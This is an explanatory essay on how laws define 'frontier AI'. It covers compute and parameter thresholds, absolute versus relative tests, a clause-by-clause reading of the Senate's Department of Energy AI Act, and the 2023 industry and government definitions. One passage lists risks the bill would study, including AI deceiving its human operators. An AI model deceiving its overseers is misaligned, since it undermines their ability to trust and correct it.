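# Frontier AI as a legal category

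## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI means the most advanced artificial intelligence at a given time. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have written rules for it, sometimes under other names, and each rule needs a definition that separates the most advanced AI from the rest. The set of frontier models is constantly changing, as Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4. People also disagree on how to define the term. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions that compare a model with the best of its day, others that also require a danger to public safety, and others based on the amount of computation, along with the view that the term is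 hype.

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill to fund AI research at the American national laboratories, defines frontier AI to include both the unexplored leading edge of research and the models that outperform the best existing ones. The term therefore covers both a field of research and a kind of model. Older definitions of AI itself differ in the same way. As Schuett (2019) pointed out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, some describe a discipline ("the science of", "the study of") and others a system. A government can fund a field, but to impose fines or require accident reports it has to identify a model and a company responsible for it.

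### The technical vocabulary

Most of the definitions start from the foundation model, an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes its version of this definition from the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. One such model might draft contracts, write software and, after further training on medical scans, help a radiologist.

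Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. When the model makes a mistake on its training data, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that the next answer is closer to the correct one. A small language model today has a few billion parameters, while the Senate bill mentions models with more than a trillion.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. For many large language models the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb:

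C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text uses 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the hours of chip time by the chips' top speed and by the share of that speed they reach in practice. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100s. These chips have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and at half that speed the training uses roughly 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

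Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the 10^26 FLOP threshold that recurs in American law is about 1,300 times the compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring a model. Testers might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds.

### Why the most advanced models get a category of their own

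The usual argument for a separate category is that the most advanced models may have dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), observes that these models are likely to do well at a very wide range of tasks, and that their developers cannot readily predict all their abilities before building them or list them all afterwards. This worry had become concrete by the spring of 2026, when, as Sexton reports, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations. The models were so good at finding ways into computer systems that the companies wanted defenders to patch their software first.

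The other argument for a frontier category is that regulation should be proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, applies an ordinary principle of regulation to AI, that heavy duties should fall on those who pose the larger risk and can bear the cost. Legislators commonly do this with a threshold, a set value above which more obligations apply. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision than small ones. A frontier category does the same for AI developers. It deliberately leaves out many harms, such as scams and deepfakes, that do not require a frontier model.

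A legal definition of frontier AI works only if companies can tell whether it covers them. The LawAI paper says that when they can't, a cautious company over-complies, paying for assessments and reports that legislators never wanted from it, while another unintentionally under-complies and faces punishment. The public is also less well protected, and enforcement costs more.

Under-compliance may also be deliberate. New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, lets employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) and the California report both cite research finding that many employers did nothing in response, a result known as "null compliance". An outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or decided that it does not apply.

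Uncertain wording also leads to litigation. A federal energy statute regulates the "small electric motor", but its definition of the term doesn't settle every dispute. In 2010 the Department of Energy specified that the term covered motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011, partly because, according to LawAI, courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. "Most advanced" is harder to measure than the size of a motor, so it is unlikely to avoid similar disputes. Very vague wording can even invalidate a law. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling against statutes so unclear that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning, and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty.

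A definition can be clear and still draw the line in the wrong place. It is over-inclusive if it catches cases that the law was not meant for, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the law was meant for. A single definition can be both. Suppose a safety law defined AI as any system that achieves goals in the world. The law would cover a chess program, which achieves its goals but needs no regulation. It would leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though legislators had such machines in mind (both examples are Schuett's). New York City ran into the problem of definition after it set up a task force in 2017 to examine its use of automated decision systems. One agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, according to O'Shaughnessy (2022), the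 task force had narrowed its aims to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

### What a definition can measure

LawAI's paper sorts the possible ingredients of a frontier definition into five kinds.

- Technical inputs are what goes into a model: training compute, the number of parameters, the size or type of the training data.
- Capabilities are what the model can do, in one field such as biology or across many. Benchmarks are the usual way to measure them.
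- Risk is the harm that the model could cause. A definition built on risk could leave out a model that is highly capable but demonstrably safe.
- What is unknown can itself be the test; the paper's word is "epistemic". A model counts as frontier for as long as regulators do not understand its abilities and dangers, and drops out of the category once they do.
- Deployment is the setting in which people use the model, and how many of them do. The EU's AI Act lists the number of registered users among the factors that regulators may weigh.

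The Senate bill's reference to unexplored research is closest to the epistemic kind, but it applies to a line of work and need not involve a finished model. This kind of test is a research criterion, whereas a capability criterion depends on what a model can do. The California report adds a developer threshold, which tests the company by its revenue or headcount, but expresses reservations about it. Such a threshold could miss a fairly small firm like DeepSeek, which built an influential model, and a revenue test could cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

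Legislators mostly care about risk, which is harder to measure than capability or compute. So they use capability as a stand-in for risk, and very often compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute is an imperfect stand-in because better methods produce more capability from the same number of operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues for definitions based directly on capabilities.

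Timing, however, favors compute thresholds. A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins, since it has to budget for the chips. It can run benchmarks only once there is a model to test, and it can count users only after release. The California report concludes that a rule about how companies handle training data, for example, is hard to tie to a test that can be run only after training. But outsiders can often repeat a benchmark, whereas verifying a compute figure may require access to records of the computing facilities. The report recommends that, if legislators use compute thresholds at all, they use them as an easy first filter for developers who may deserve a closer look. That seems reasonable given the trade-off, though it leaves open what the closer look should involve.

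### Tests that move and tests that stay put

An absolute test uses a fixed value, such as 10^26 FLOP, until someone amends it. A relative test compares a model with other models, called the comparison set, so its outcome changes as those models improve.

A relative threshold can stop covering a model that an absolute threshold would still cover. Suppose the largest training run to date used 5×10^26 FLOP, and a law covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The cut-off is then 5×10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP is covered. If someone completes a run five times as large a year later, the cut-off rises to 2.5×10^26 FLOP and the law no longer covers the model, although the model hasn't changed. An absolute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover it.

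Growth of that order is realistic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the compute of frontier models has historically grown by a factor of four to five a year. The paper projects how much computing power the industry will have, divides it among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counts how many models each kind of threshold would catch.

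| Threshold | Models caught (median forecast) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14–16 new models each year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 |

By one account, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. The forecasts use a database of notable models, so the totals are probably low, particularly for models well behind the leaders. Whatever the exact figures, a fixed threshold comes to cover ordinary models unless someone keeps raising it. A frontier-connected threshold, a fixed fraction of the largest training run to date, covers a roughly constant number of models.

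The relative test also has a drawback, because a developer must know what its rivals have done before it can classify its own model, and rivals do not always publish their figures. The EU combines the two approaches. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act singles out models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP is one of them, though the developer may argue otherwise.

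### Who writes the definition, and what depends on it

How easily a definition can be amended depends partly on who wrote it. Legislatures write statutory definitions into laws, and government agencies write regulatory definitions into rules. Agencies can usually revise their rules faster than a legislature can revise a statute, and they tend to know more about the technology. But a statute has more democratic authority and is harder to overturn in court. Laws often combine the two types of definition. For electric motors, Congress supplied the general meaning and the Department of Energy specified the horsepower.

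That arrangement has become riskier in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. A court hearing the motor case today might choose for itself whichever of the two readings it found more faithful to the statute. LawAI concludes that if Congress wants an agency to define "frontier model" and later redefine it as needed, Congress should explicitly grant that power in the statute.

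How exact a definition needs to be depends on its legal effect. In the Senate bill, the term "frontier AI" mostly determines where public money goes. The bill would have had the Secretary of Energy develop the mathematics and computer science "needed for frontier AI", train students in it, and set up at least eight research centres with at least $30 million a year each. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, put funding for the whole initiative at $2.4 billion a year. The U.S. Senate's energy committee reported the bill in November 2024, but it never became law. A loose definition does limited harm here. If officials misjudge what counts as the frontier, some money goes to a less adventurous project, and they can choose differently the next year.

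Definitions that impose duties have to meet a higher standard, because a company must be able to tell in advance whether they apply to it, and faces a penalty if it gets this wrong. A company facing audits and fines would also like "frontier AI" to be narrow enough to exclude its own models, whereas a laboratory applying for a grant would like the term to be as broad as possible.

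## The Department of Energy AI Act defines frontier AI as research and as models

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) on 10 July 2024. The bill would have given a legal basis to Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), an initiative the Department of Energy had announced that May. The department runs 17 national laboratories, several of the most powerful scientific supercomputers and the American nuclear stockpile, and it wanted AI models trained on its own scientific data. That July, the trade publication Utility Dive quoted the department's aim to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". Rick Stevens, who led computing at Argonne National Laboratory and helped design FASST, told an advisory committee that companies would not do this work because, although they were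 interested in models for science, they couldn't afford to build them, according to the American Institute of Physics report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024).

The U.S. Senate's energy committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024. Two days later Manchin reported it with a substitute, a complete replacement text, and the Senate placed it on its calendar. The substitute kept the definition of frontier AI word for word, but dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum sum for each research centre that were in the Senate bill as introduced. The committee filed no written report, so it left no official explanation of the definitions. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

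The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the companion bill H.R. 9671, never uses the term "frontier AI". Where the Senate bill refers to mathematics "needed for frontier AI", the House bill refers to mathematics "needed for advanced artificial intelligence systems", and it doesn't define "advanced". Its budget was also much smaller, at $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030. The last action that AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) lists for the House bill is a committee's approval on 25 September 2024. No later bill or law appears to have adopted the Senate's definition.

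### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 3(5) of the U.S. Senate bill defines frontier AI in two paragraphs. Paragraph (A) covers the "leading edge" of AI research, on two conditions: the work "remains unexplored", and people regard it as the hardest in the field. The word "including" then introduces a group of models. Clause (i) describes these models as ones "that exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and clause (ii) adds "many of which perform a wide variety of tasks". Paragraph (B) also includes every AI model with more than a trillion parameters.

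The opening phrase is the research criterion, and taken literally it nearly contradicts itself. The leading edge of research is usually the furthest point researchers have reached, which is no longer unexplored. The drafters presumably meant the questions just beyond that point, which people can state but can't yet answer. Even then, "unexplored" is a matter of degree. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a large model keep learning from new material without forgetting some of the old, but researchers had been publishing on the problem since the 1980s.

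It is also unclear whose exploration counts. Stevens showed the advisory committee in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* that companies had overtaken universities as the main builders of significant machine-learning systems. Companies keep much of what they try private, so a national laboratory could spend three years on a method that a company had already tried and dropped. Under the literal wording, the laboratory's project would never have been frontier AI, and nobody there could have known that.

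The word "remains" makes the status temporary. Research stops counting as frontier AI once someone has explored it successfully, and presumably also after a well-documented failure. This is sensible for a grant programme, which should move its money on to the next open question. But it is awkward for the parts of the bill that call for deploying frontier AI systems, because engineers rarely deploy unexplored techniques.

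The bill does not say who decides what is "considered to be the most challenging", though it names a decision-maker elsewhere. Its list of AI risks for the department to study ends with any other emerging risk "as determined by the Secretary" of Energy, and its section on permits has the Secretary choose which further agencies to consult. Perhaps the drafters wanted the general opinion of AI researchers to count, but in practice the Secretary would have decided, probably on the advice of the scientists who review proposals. Because "and" joins the two conditions, frontier AI excludes both untried ideas that would be easy to test and very hard problems that many people have already worked through.

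How the definition applies to models depends mostly on the word "including". American courts normally take it to introduce examples that do not narrow the general term. A park rule against "vehicles, including motorcycles with engines above 125 cc" still applies to cars. So a research project that has produced no model can be frontier AI. If the two clauses were conditions instead, only models could qualify, and the reference to research would add almost nothing to the definition.

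The comparison with the park rule is imperfect, because a motorcycle is a vehicle, but a model is a very large set of numbers and the software to run them, which is not literally research. But people do talk this way. A hospital might advertise "our cancer research, including two new vaccines", and readers would understand that the vaccines were products or subjects of the research. A model can be either. It is a product of research if its developers had to invent something to train it, and a subject of research while people are still finding out what it can do. The second sense also partly explains the word "unexplored", since developers often cannot list a new model's abilities even after they have built it.

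Clauses (i) and (ii) follow, almost word for word, a definition that AI companies published in 2023. The comparison in clause (i) has separate difficulties. The phrase "many of which" in the Senate version is peculiar because a definition normally states what all members of a category have in common. Defining birds as animals, "many of which can fly", does not help anyone decide whether a penguin is a bird. Clause (ii) likewise cannot exclude any particular model, because a model that performs only one task may be outside the "many".

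The drafters may have left the definition loose deliberately. AIP reported that each FASST model would support a specific field, unlike the general-purpose models that dominate the commercial market. Stevens gave eleven examples, including models for particle physics, nuclear security and the electric grid. Requiring every frontier model to perform a wide variety of tasks could have excluded the department's own models. Because the text says "many of which", a model that only designs new materials can qualify if superiority in a single field satisfies clause (i), which the bill also leaves unclear.

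### A reading that holds together, and three tests

The definition is coherent if it gives three separate ways to qualify as frontier AI. AI research qualifies while it addresses hard questions that have no published answer. A model qualifies while it outperforms existing models, in general or in its own field, because such a model is a product or subject of that research. A model with more than a trillion parameters qualifies regardless of its age or ability.

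This reading is generous to the drafters. A stricter reading could treat the models in clause (i) as examples of unexplored research, which must themselves be unexplored and among the hardest work in the field. But developers can often beat existing models by applying a known method with more chips and data, and the strict reading would exclude the resulting models even though clause (i) describes them exactly. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this.

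A laboratory's idea for a new training method is frontier AI if reviewers agree that it is both untried and very hard, even if no model exists yet. The word "including" in the definition only introduces examples, so a model is not required. A small adjustment to a standard method would not qualify, because it is untried but easy.

A new model that sets records on most benchmarks is frontier AI under clause (i), regardless of how original its design is. It loses this status when other models overtake it. If scientists then began new research on the model, for example to study an ability that nobody understood, that project would be frontier AI, but it is debatable whether the model itself would be.

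The third case is a model that has more than a trillion parameters but is no longer the best at anything. It fails the research criterion and clause (i), but paragraph (B) would still cover it until Congress amended the law. Reading (B) as subject to (A) would avoid this result, since only very large models at the leading edge would count. But (B) would then add very little, and courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that gives it no effect.

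### The trillion-parameter clause

The old model in the third case already existed when the senators introduced the bill. Six weeks earlier, Stevens had put OpenAI's GPT-4 at "about 1.8 trillion parameters" on a slide for the department's advisers. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023, so the number is an outside estimate. If it is roughly right, the clause would have covered a model that was more than a year old and had millions of users.

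The same slides show why size is a poor guide to capability. Meta was then training a version of Llama 3 with about 400 billion parameters, which Stevens judged "close to GPT-4o", OpenAI's newest model at the time. A model of that size would have needed to qualify in some other way. Stevens also listed a trend towards matching the capability of larger models with smaller ones trained on better data. The clause is therefore too broad for large old models and, if used alone, too narrow for good small ones.

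The clause also does not specify whether to count a model's total parameters or only its active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the two counts are equal. A mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters than total parameters because it contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

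To simplify, suppose a model has 100 billion parameters that every token passes through and 16 experts with 100 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.7 trillion. If the router picks two experts per token, 300 billion parameters are active (100 billion plus 2 × 100 billion). The computation depends on the active number, so that is the P to use in the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D. With 15 trillion training tokens, Stevens's figure for GPT-4, the results are as follows.

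| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Over a trillion in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1.7 trillion | 300 billion | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Dense | 900 billion | 900 billion | 8.1×10^25 FLOP | No |
| Dense | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | Yes |

"AI models with more than 1,000,000,000,000 parameters" most naturally refers to total parameters. Read that way, the clause covers the mixture-of-experts model but not the 900-billion-parameter dense model, although the dense model takes three times as much computation to train. If only active parameters counted, the clause would cover neither. Many engineers believe that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, in which case its status would also depend on which parameters count.

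The drafters' reason for choosing a trillion parameters is unknown. They may have chosen it to match the compute threshold then in use. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9×10^25 FLOP, just short of the 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Stevens expressed that threshold as a machine running at ten exaflops, or 10^19 operations a second, for 100 days, which comes to 8.6×10^25. Both figures are close to the threshold, but there is no evidence that anyone on the committee did these calculations, and the drafters may have chosen a trillion simply because it is a round number.

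The clause makes more sense as a rule about which work is eligible for funding. Companies had probably already built models with more than a trillion parameters, so a national laboratory that wanted to build one of that size for open science could not easily have called the work unexplored. Under paragraph (B), the work would have counted as frontier AI anyway. The paragraph also covers an old commercial model like GPT-4, but that hardly matters for funding, because nobody was going to pay OpenAI to rebuild it.

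### Where the bill uses the term

Outside the definition, "frontier AI" appears six times in the reported text, with shifting meanings.

| Part of the bill | What the passage provides | What "frontier AI" seems to mean there |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | The department's datasets are an asset for developing frontier AI models | Models |
| Computing | The Secretary is to build energy-efficient hardware and software for frontier AI systems | Working systems |
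| Research | The Secretary has three years to develop the mathematics, computer science and engineering that frontier AI needs | Research or models |
| Partnerships | The department is to work with other agencies, universities and international organisations on developing and deploying frontier AI systems | Working systems |
| Workforce | Students are to get training in frontier AI for science, energy and national security | A field of study |
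| Research centres | Each centre is to keep the department's frontier AI research suited to its missions | Research |

No single meaning fits all six passages. Replacing the term with the opening words of the definition turns "frontier AI research" into research into the leading edge of research, and has the partnerships deploying things that remain unexplored. But if frontier AI meant only models, it would be odd to train students "in" it as a discipline. The drafters seem to have wanted one label for both the field and the models it produces, which would explain the combined definition.

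Section 4(c), the part of the bill that deals with danger, applies to artificial intelligence systems in general and does not use the term "frontier AI". It would have had the Secretary study risks such as help with nuclear weapons, malicious software and the deception of human operators. Under the bill's definition of a "foundation model", borrowed from Executive Order 14110, a model must perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Elsewhere the bill would have required the Secretary to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science. Read literally, this means building models that are good at dangerous tasks or can easily be made so. The definition of frontier AI has no such requirement, so a harmless model that predicts the weather better than any other could be frontier AI without being a foundation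 model.

### What Congress and the White House used instead

Congress funded AI for science in 2025, providing $150 million for work with the department's data, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section's heading refers to "transformational" models, and its text directs the Secretary to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The section defines artificial intelligence and the "American science cloud", a shared computing system for researchers, but does not define "transformational" or "self-improving".

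In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science under the Department of Energy. The order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not define frontier AI. It describes the models by their use, as "scientific foundation models" and "domain-specific foundation models", together with AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. It refers to a frontier only once, when it calls AI as a whole a frontier of discovery and economic growth. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the order's tasks appear to fit the $150 million appropriation, and that an executive order cannot by itself create funding or legal authority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025), introduced that December, would give the order the force of law.

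The order directs effort by having the Secretary list, within 60 days, at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance, in areas such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then reviews the list, and the Secretary updates it every year. This avoids several of the difficulties in S. 4664. Nobody has to determine whether a model is the most advanced of its day, a named official decides what is important by a set date, and a challenge can come off the list once someone has met it.

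The department has since changed its vocabulary again. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 18 newly selected projects as advancing "the frontiers of Super Intelligence (SI) for science", and counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. FASST's old web address now leads to the department's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses "SI" much as the department used to use "AI".

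### Whether vagueness matters when the law only spends money

There are good reasons to define terms loosely in a research programme. S. 4664 would not have imposed obligations on companies for doing frontier AI work. Nobody could predict which research questions would still be open in five years, and a tight definition might have limited the department to whatever looked advanced in 2024. Officials would also have been guided by a strategic plan with specific goals, merit review for the research centres and an annual report to Congress on findings and spending. The definition seems to have mattered little, since the House bill lists very similar activities without using the term.

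Critics of loose wording can reply that research money is limited, and that a label which fits almost any AI project can draw funds away from other science. The Genesis Mission has led to such a dispute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the mission's funding comes from the department's regular annual budget, and that some of it supports work the department's Office of Science was already funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejected press accounts that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The dispute shows that scientists outside a favoured category could lose funding, but it is weak evidence about S. 4664 because the facts are contested and the dispute doesn't involve a definition of frontier AI.

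Vague terms also make the results hard for Congress to check. The Secretary would have had three years to develop the mathematics and computer science needed for frontier AI. Nobody could have shown that the Secretary had missed the deadline, since almost any new mathematics for AI would have met the requirement.

The definition could also have been too narrow. Stevens told the advisers that much of the work in building and deploying FASST's models was "engineering". The plan called for about ten frontier models a year and roughly 2,000 staff, with a great deal of time spent turning scientific data into usable training material. Cleaning data is necessary, but few people would call it unexplored or the most challenging. An official who applied the research criterion literally might have refused to count a large part of the programme as frontier AI.

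A longer-term risk is that legislators copy definitions from one law to another. S. 4664 and section 50404 both took their definitions of artificial intelligence from a 2020 act, and S. 4664 took its foundation-model wording from an executive order that required companies to report on their models. If Congress had enacted the frontier definition for a grant programme, a later drafter could have copied it into a law with penalties.

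### The same words in a law with penalties

Suppose Congress had copied section 3(5) into a law requiring every developer of frontier AI to report serious accidents within 15 days or pay a fine. A graduate student with a difficult, untested idea would count as working on frontier AI, even without a system that could have an accident. A company whose model was used in thousands of hospitals might be exempt because its methods were familiar and a rival had overtaken it the month before.

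A company that had failed to report an accident could also dispute after the fact whether its research counted as frontier AI. Its expert could testify that the research was routine while the government's expert called it the most challenging in the field, and the law would give a judge no way to choose between them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the department's view. The company could also argue that the law was too vague to enforce against anyone.

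Only the trillion-parameter clause would give a developer a number to check, so lawyers and regulators would probably come to rely on it. In practice, the law would then cover models based on their size rather than on whether they are at the leading edge of AI. A developer could stop at 990 billion parameters to stay under the threshold. The developer of the mixture-of-experts model described above could argue that only the 300 billion parameters active on a given token should count.

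A drafter could fix some of these problems by specifying total parameters, naming an official to decide doubtful cases and setting the date on which a developer must classify its model. The drafter would also have to remove the reference to research. Apart from the parameter count, the main test left in section 3(5) would then be clause (i), the comparison with the most advanced existing models.

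## Exceeding or matching the best existing models: the definitions of 2023

The comparison in clause (i) comes from the AI industry. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a trade organisation. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…* (Confino, 2023) described it as an effort to craft new rules for the technology, though the Forum now says it does not lobby. In their announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that handle many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The Senate bill later loosened the task requirement with the words "many of which".

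Five days before the Forum's announcement, the White House had published voluntary commitments from the same four companies and from Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their systems' security before release. Where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text, which appears in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed by AI*, gives as examples of that frontier OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

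Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, then used the same comparison in the summit's joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The EU's AI Act also has a "match or exceed" test.

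The Frontier Model Forum has since changed its definition. For membership purposes, it now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months".

### The definitions as formulas

Suppose a single number, S(m), measures the capability of a model m. Each definition then compares S(m) with the highest score in some set of models.

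| Definition | m is a frontier model if | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Forum, July 2023 | S(m) > highest score in the set | Existing models |
| White House, July 2023 | S(m) > highest score in the set | Released models |
| UK paper and Bletchley Declaration, autumn 2023 | S(m) ≥ highest score in the set | Today's most advanced models |
| Forum, later rule | S(m) > highest score in the set | Other models widely deployed for at least 12 months |

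As the formula shows, the Forum's founding definition, read literally, stops covering a model once that model counts as existing. Suppose a company builds a model that scores 75, when the previous record was 70. The highest score among existing models is now 75, and the new model does not exceed it. The Forum offered membership to organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models", but on this reading no model could still be a frontier model by the time it was deployed.

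The founders obviously meant to compare a new model with other models. A drafter could express this by excluding the model itself from the comparison set, so that it stays in the category until another model equals or beats it. Alternatively, the drafter could set the comparison date just before the model's release, so that a model that qualifies then stays in the category permanently.

"Match or exceed" avoids the flaw, since every model at least matches itself. A record-holder stays in the category until a better model appears.

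The White House text has a different problem, because the word "current" is ambiguous. It could refer to the day of the announcement, which would make the test absolute, with GPT-4 and the other named models as the permanent standard. It could also refer to the day someone applies the test, so that the standard rises with each better release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took the promises to cover only the next generation of models, which fits both readings. The difference matters because the companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. After a few years, the fixed standard would cover nearly every serious new model, while the rising one would cover only those that surpassed all earlier models.

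"Today's" in the British definition is ambiguous in the same way. The UK government adopted the definition "for the purposes of the Summit", so nobody needed to decide what it would mean in 2026, but a legislator who copied it would have to decide.

### Five models, tested twice

An invented example shows how much the tests' results differ. Five companies release models A to E, every earlier model scored below 60, and scores do not change after release. The table gives each model's status on its release day and in October 2026. The "exceeds" column compares each model only with other models, as the Forum's founders presumably intended.

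| Model | Score | Release | Exceeds the best | Matches or exceeds the best | 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | January 2025 | Yes, then no | Yes, then no | Yes, then no |
| B | 70 | September 2025 | Yes, then no | Yes, then no | Yes, then yes |
| C | 70 | March 2026 | No, then no | Yes, then no | Yes, then no |
| D | 68 | April 2026 | No, then no | No, then no | Yes, then no |
| E | 75 | June 2026 | Yes, then yes | Yes, then yes | Yes, then yes |

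Model C shows the problem with "exceed" most clearly. It can do as much as B, and presumably as much harm, but it never enters the category because B came first. Its arrival also removes B, which no longer exceeds every other model. From March until June 2026 there is therefore no frontier model, although B and C are tied as the most capable. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days of the White House announcement that the commitments would not apply to a new system that was only as capable as GPT-4. A company could therefore avoid the commitments by letting a rival go first.

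"Match or exceed" includes C but still excludes D, which is two points behind, a gap that may be due to chance. If the score is the number of tasks a model solves out of a hundred, a model that scores 70 could easily get 65 or 75 on another hundred equally hard tasks, because the standard error is about 4.6 points. D might well beat B on another set of tasks. The distinction between "exceed" and "match or exceed" is also hard to apply to real benchmarks, because an exact tie is partly luck.

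A margin would help. If the category covered every model within five points of the best, D would qualify at release. In October 2026, when E holds the record with 75, B and C would still qualify but D would not.

The British paper's phrase "today's most advanced models" more plausibly refers to a leading group than to the single best model. The paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples of frontier AI, whereas CNAS had described GPT-4 in July 2023 as the best general-purpose system. If the standard had been the single best model, the models behind Claude and Bard would have had to equal GPT-4 to qualify. But the paper gives no way to tell how far behind a model can fall before it leaves the group.

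### Which day counts

The results also depend on when the comparison takes place. Suppose C's developer finished training it in August 2025, a month before B came out. C beat every other model at that point, but by its release in March 2026 it only tied with the best. A company that has promised to test its frontier models before release needs to classify them before then, and a competitor's announcement between classification and release can change the classification.

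If the comparison is repeated later, B and C leave the category under "match or exceed" when E comes out in June 2026. This hardly matters for a promise to test before release, which B's developer should already have kept, but it would end any duty to report accidents, even if B had more users than ever.

Legislators could avoid that by making the status permanent. But then A would still be a frontier model in October 2026, fifteen points behind the leader, and the list would grow every year. The White House promises mostly covered steps to take before release, so this problem largely didn't affect them.

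### The 12-month rule

The Forum says it chose its later definition because it wanted a wider set of members than the few companies with a state-of-the-art model at any given moment. The definition has that effect in the example, where all five models qualify on release and all five, including A, are frontier models in August 2026.

By September 2026 B has been out for twelve months, which raises the standard for every other model from 60 to 70. A, C and D then stop being frontier models. B remains one, because the rule compares it with "all other models" and the only others old enough scored 60 or less. So in October 2026 B is a frontier model and C is not, although they have the same score and C is six months newer. B loses the status in March 2027, when C has been out for a year, because B does not outperform it.

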